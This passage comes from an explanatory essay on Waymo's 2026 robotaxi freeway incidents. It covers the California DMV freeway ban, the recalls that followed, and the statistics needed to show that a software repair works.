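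The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. The department noted that these incidents followed both an earlier restriction and the corrective actions after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

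After those two November incidents and before the ban, Waymo restricted where its cars drove to keep them away from freeway closures, but three days later, on 9 November, three more cars drove through coned-off sections, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). A restriction like this works only if the company knows where the closures are or the cars can recognise them, and recognition was one of the things that had failed.

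Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the fault lay in learned software. The company left the cause blank in the amended filing it submitted on 2 July. It described the defect as the cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Learned components typically handle the recognition of cones and signs. The software that sets priorities among hazards could be learned or hand-written, and a repair to each would need different evidence.

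It's also unclear whether the June software helped. Thirteen cars entered construction zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. According to Infobae, 11 entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and the November recall, and Waymo had stopped driverless freeway rides six weeks into that period. The totals are similar, but Waymo's cars may have driven more freeway miles in the second period. The later recall covered about 4,500 cars, and Waymo had enlarged its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. If freeway driving had doubled, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than half. To settle the question, Waymo would have to publish the number of freeway miles or, better, the number of closures its cars encountered.

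The 13 spring incidents were also not fully independent. They happened on three days, because cars with the same software reached similar closures at around the same time. Three days with incidents in 38 is roughly one every 13 days. At that rate, if unrepaired cars had stayed on the freeways for the nine days between the first update and the return, they would have had about an even chance of no incidents. A week or two without incidents would therefore have been poor evidence that the repair worked. Waymo presumably also relied on simulation and supervised driving, but the filing doesn't describe those tests.

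Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One followed a collision that happened after a traffic officer directing a car became temporarily obstructed, and the other covered closed freeway lanes. Waymo had already finished the update for the first but was still working on the remedy for the second, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

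An earlier recall shows how an update can introduce a fault. In late 2025, some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) limits the defect to software released from 20 August onwards and before the 5 November release. That suggests the August release broke behaviour that had worked before, which regression tests are meant to detect. The Straits Times reported that in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

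California's response to the freeway incidents was close to task-based certification. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let the state limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives when public safety requires it. Waymo lost its approval for freeways but could keep driving on city streets, where the evidence for it was much stronger.

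To return, Waymo has to show the department that it has taken effective corrective action and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department hasn't announced a failure rate or a confidence level. By contrast, the Pentagon set a figure of 75 hours after the minehunting vehicle's Nunn-McCurdy breach, so people could debate whether the Navy had reached it.

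A comparable condition for Waymo might be 90% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the freeway closures it encounters. Meeting it would take about 2,300 independent encounters without an entry, and seven cars reaching the same closure on the same night would count as little more than one encounter. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect those encounters before any driverless car returns to freeways. Whenever a specialist takes over near a closure, someone will have to decide whether the car would have stopped by itself.
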